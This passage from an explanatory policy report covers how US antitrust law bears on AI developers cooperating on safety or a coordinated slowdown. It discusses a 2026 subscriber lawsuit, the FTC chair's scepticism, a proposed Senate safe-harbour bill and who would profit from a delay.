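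The case for concentration therefore depends on slowing the race, and it requires the government to keep out new entrants, including foreign ones. A licence would be easier to justify if the holder could lose it for neglecting safety.

### Agreements among rivals

AI developers that agreed to keep prices high to pay for safety would almost certainly be breaking US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings, but the court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

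Other kinds of cooperation are easier to defend. Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists several, including testing each other's models, sharing near-miss reports, and sharing computing power for safety work. Pooled computing power would make safety cheaper for small developers, which could weaken the budget channel. Felstead also considers an agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold, which is legally riskier because it limits what competitors produce.

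Uncertainty about the law may discourage even harmless cooperation. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in the last weeks of the previous administration without replacing them, according to CEI, a free-market advocacy group. ProMarket reports that the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm is that companies never start some projects. It cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on the market. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models, so antitrust law may not be the main obstacle. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room to cooperate than the public debate suggests.

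The dispute became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. He asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, though Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

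Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object only to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. They will have to prove there was an agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough.

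Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was also sceptical. He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together, Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Yet Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the Accord, in which the same companies promise to meet regularly and set safety standards.

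A narrower Senate bill, Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would give developers a legal defence if they cooperate in good faith solely to address specified AI security risks. Schnabel and Crane support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) because they think antitrust law should not deter legitimate security work.

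Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One suggested the Justice Department could review proposed projects in advance. Such a review would make government action less likely but wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the subscribers'. Another expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

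### Who would keep the profits from a slowdown

An agreement among AI developers could bring about a slowdown that no single developer can achieve alone. Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes Anthropic as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If that is true, a legal ban on such an agreement keeps Anthropic moving faster than it thinks wise.

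But a slowdown would also protect profits. Suppose a developer sells a trillion tokens a month from its best model at $50 per million, and would have to cut the price to $20 once a rival released an equally good model. If usage stayed the same, each month that an agreement delayed the rival's release would earn the developer an extra $30 million. The delay would give its staff more time for testing, but the company could use the time and the money to prepare its next model.

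In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Even if the companies are sincere, a lawful agreement would need to exclude discussion of prices and customers, specify the tests developers must run during the delay, and let an outsider check that they ran them.

A law could impose the same delay without requiring rivals to agree. The subscribers say they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation. The delay would still keep prices from falling for a while, so the law too would have to specify what safety work developers must do in that time.
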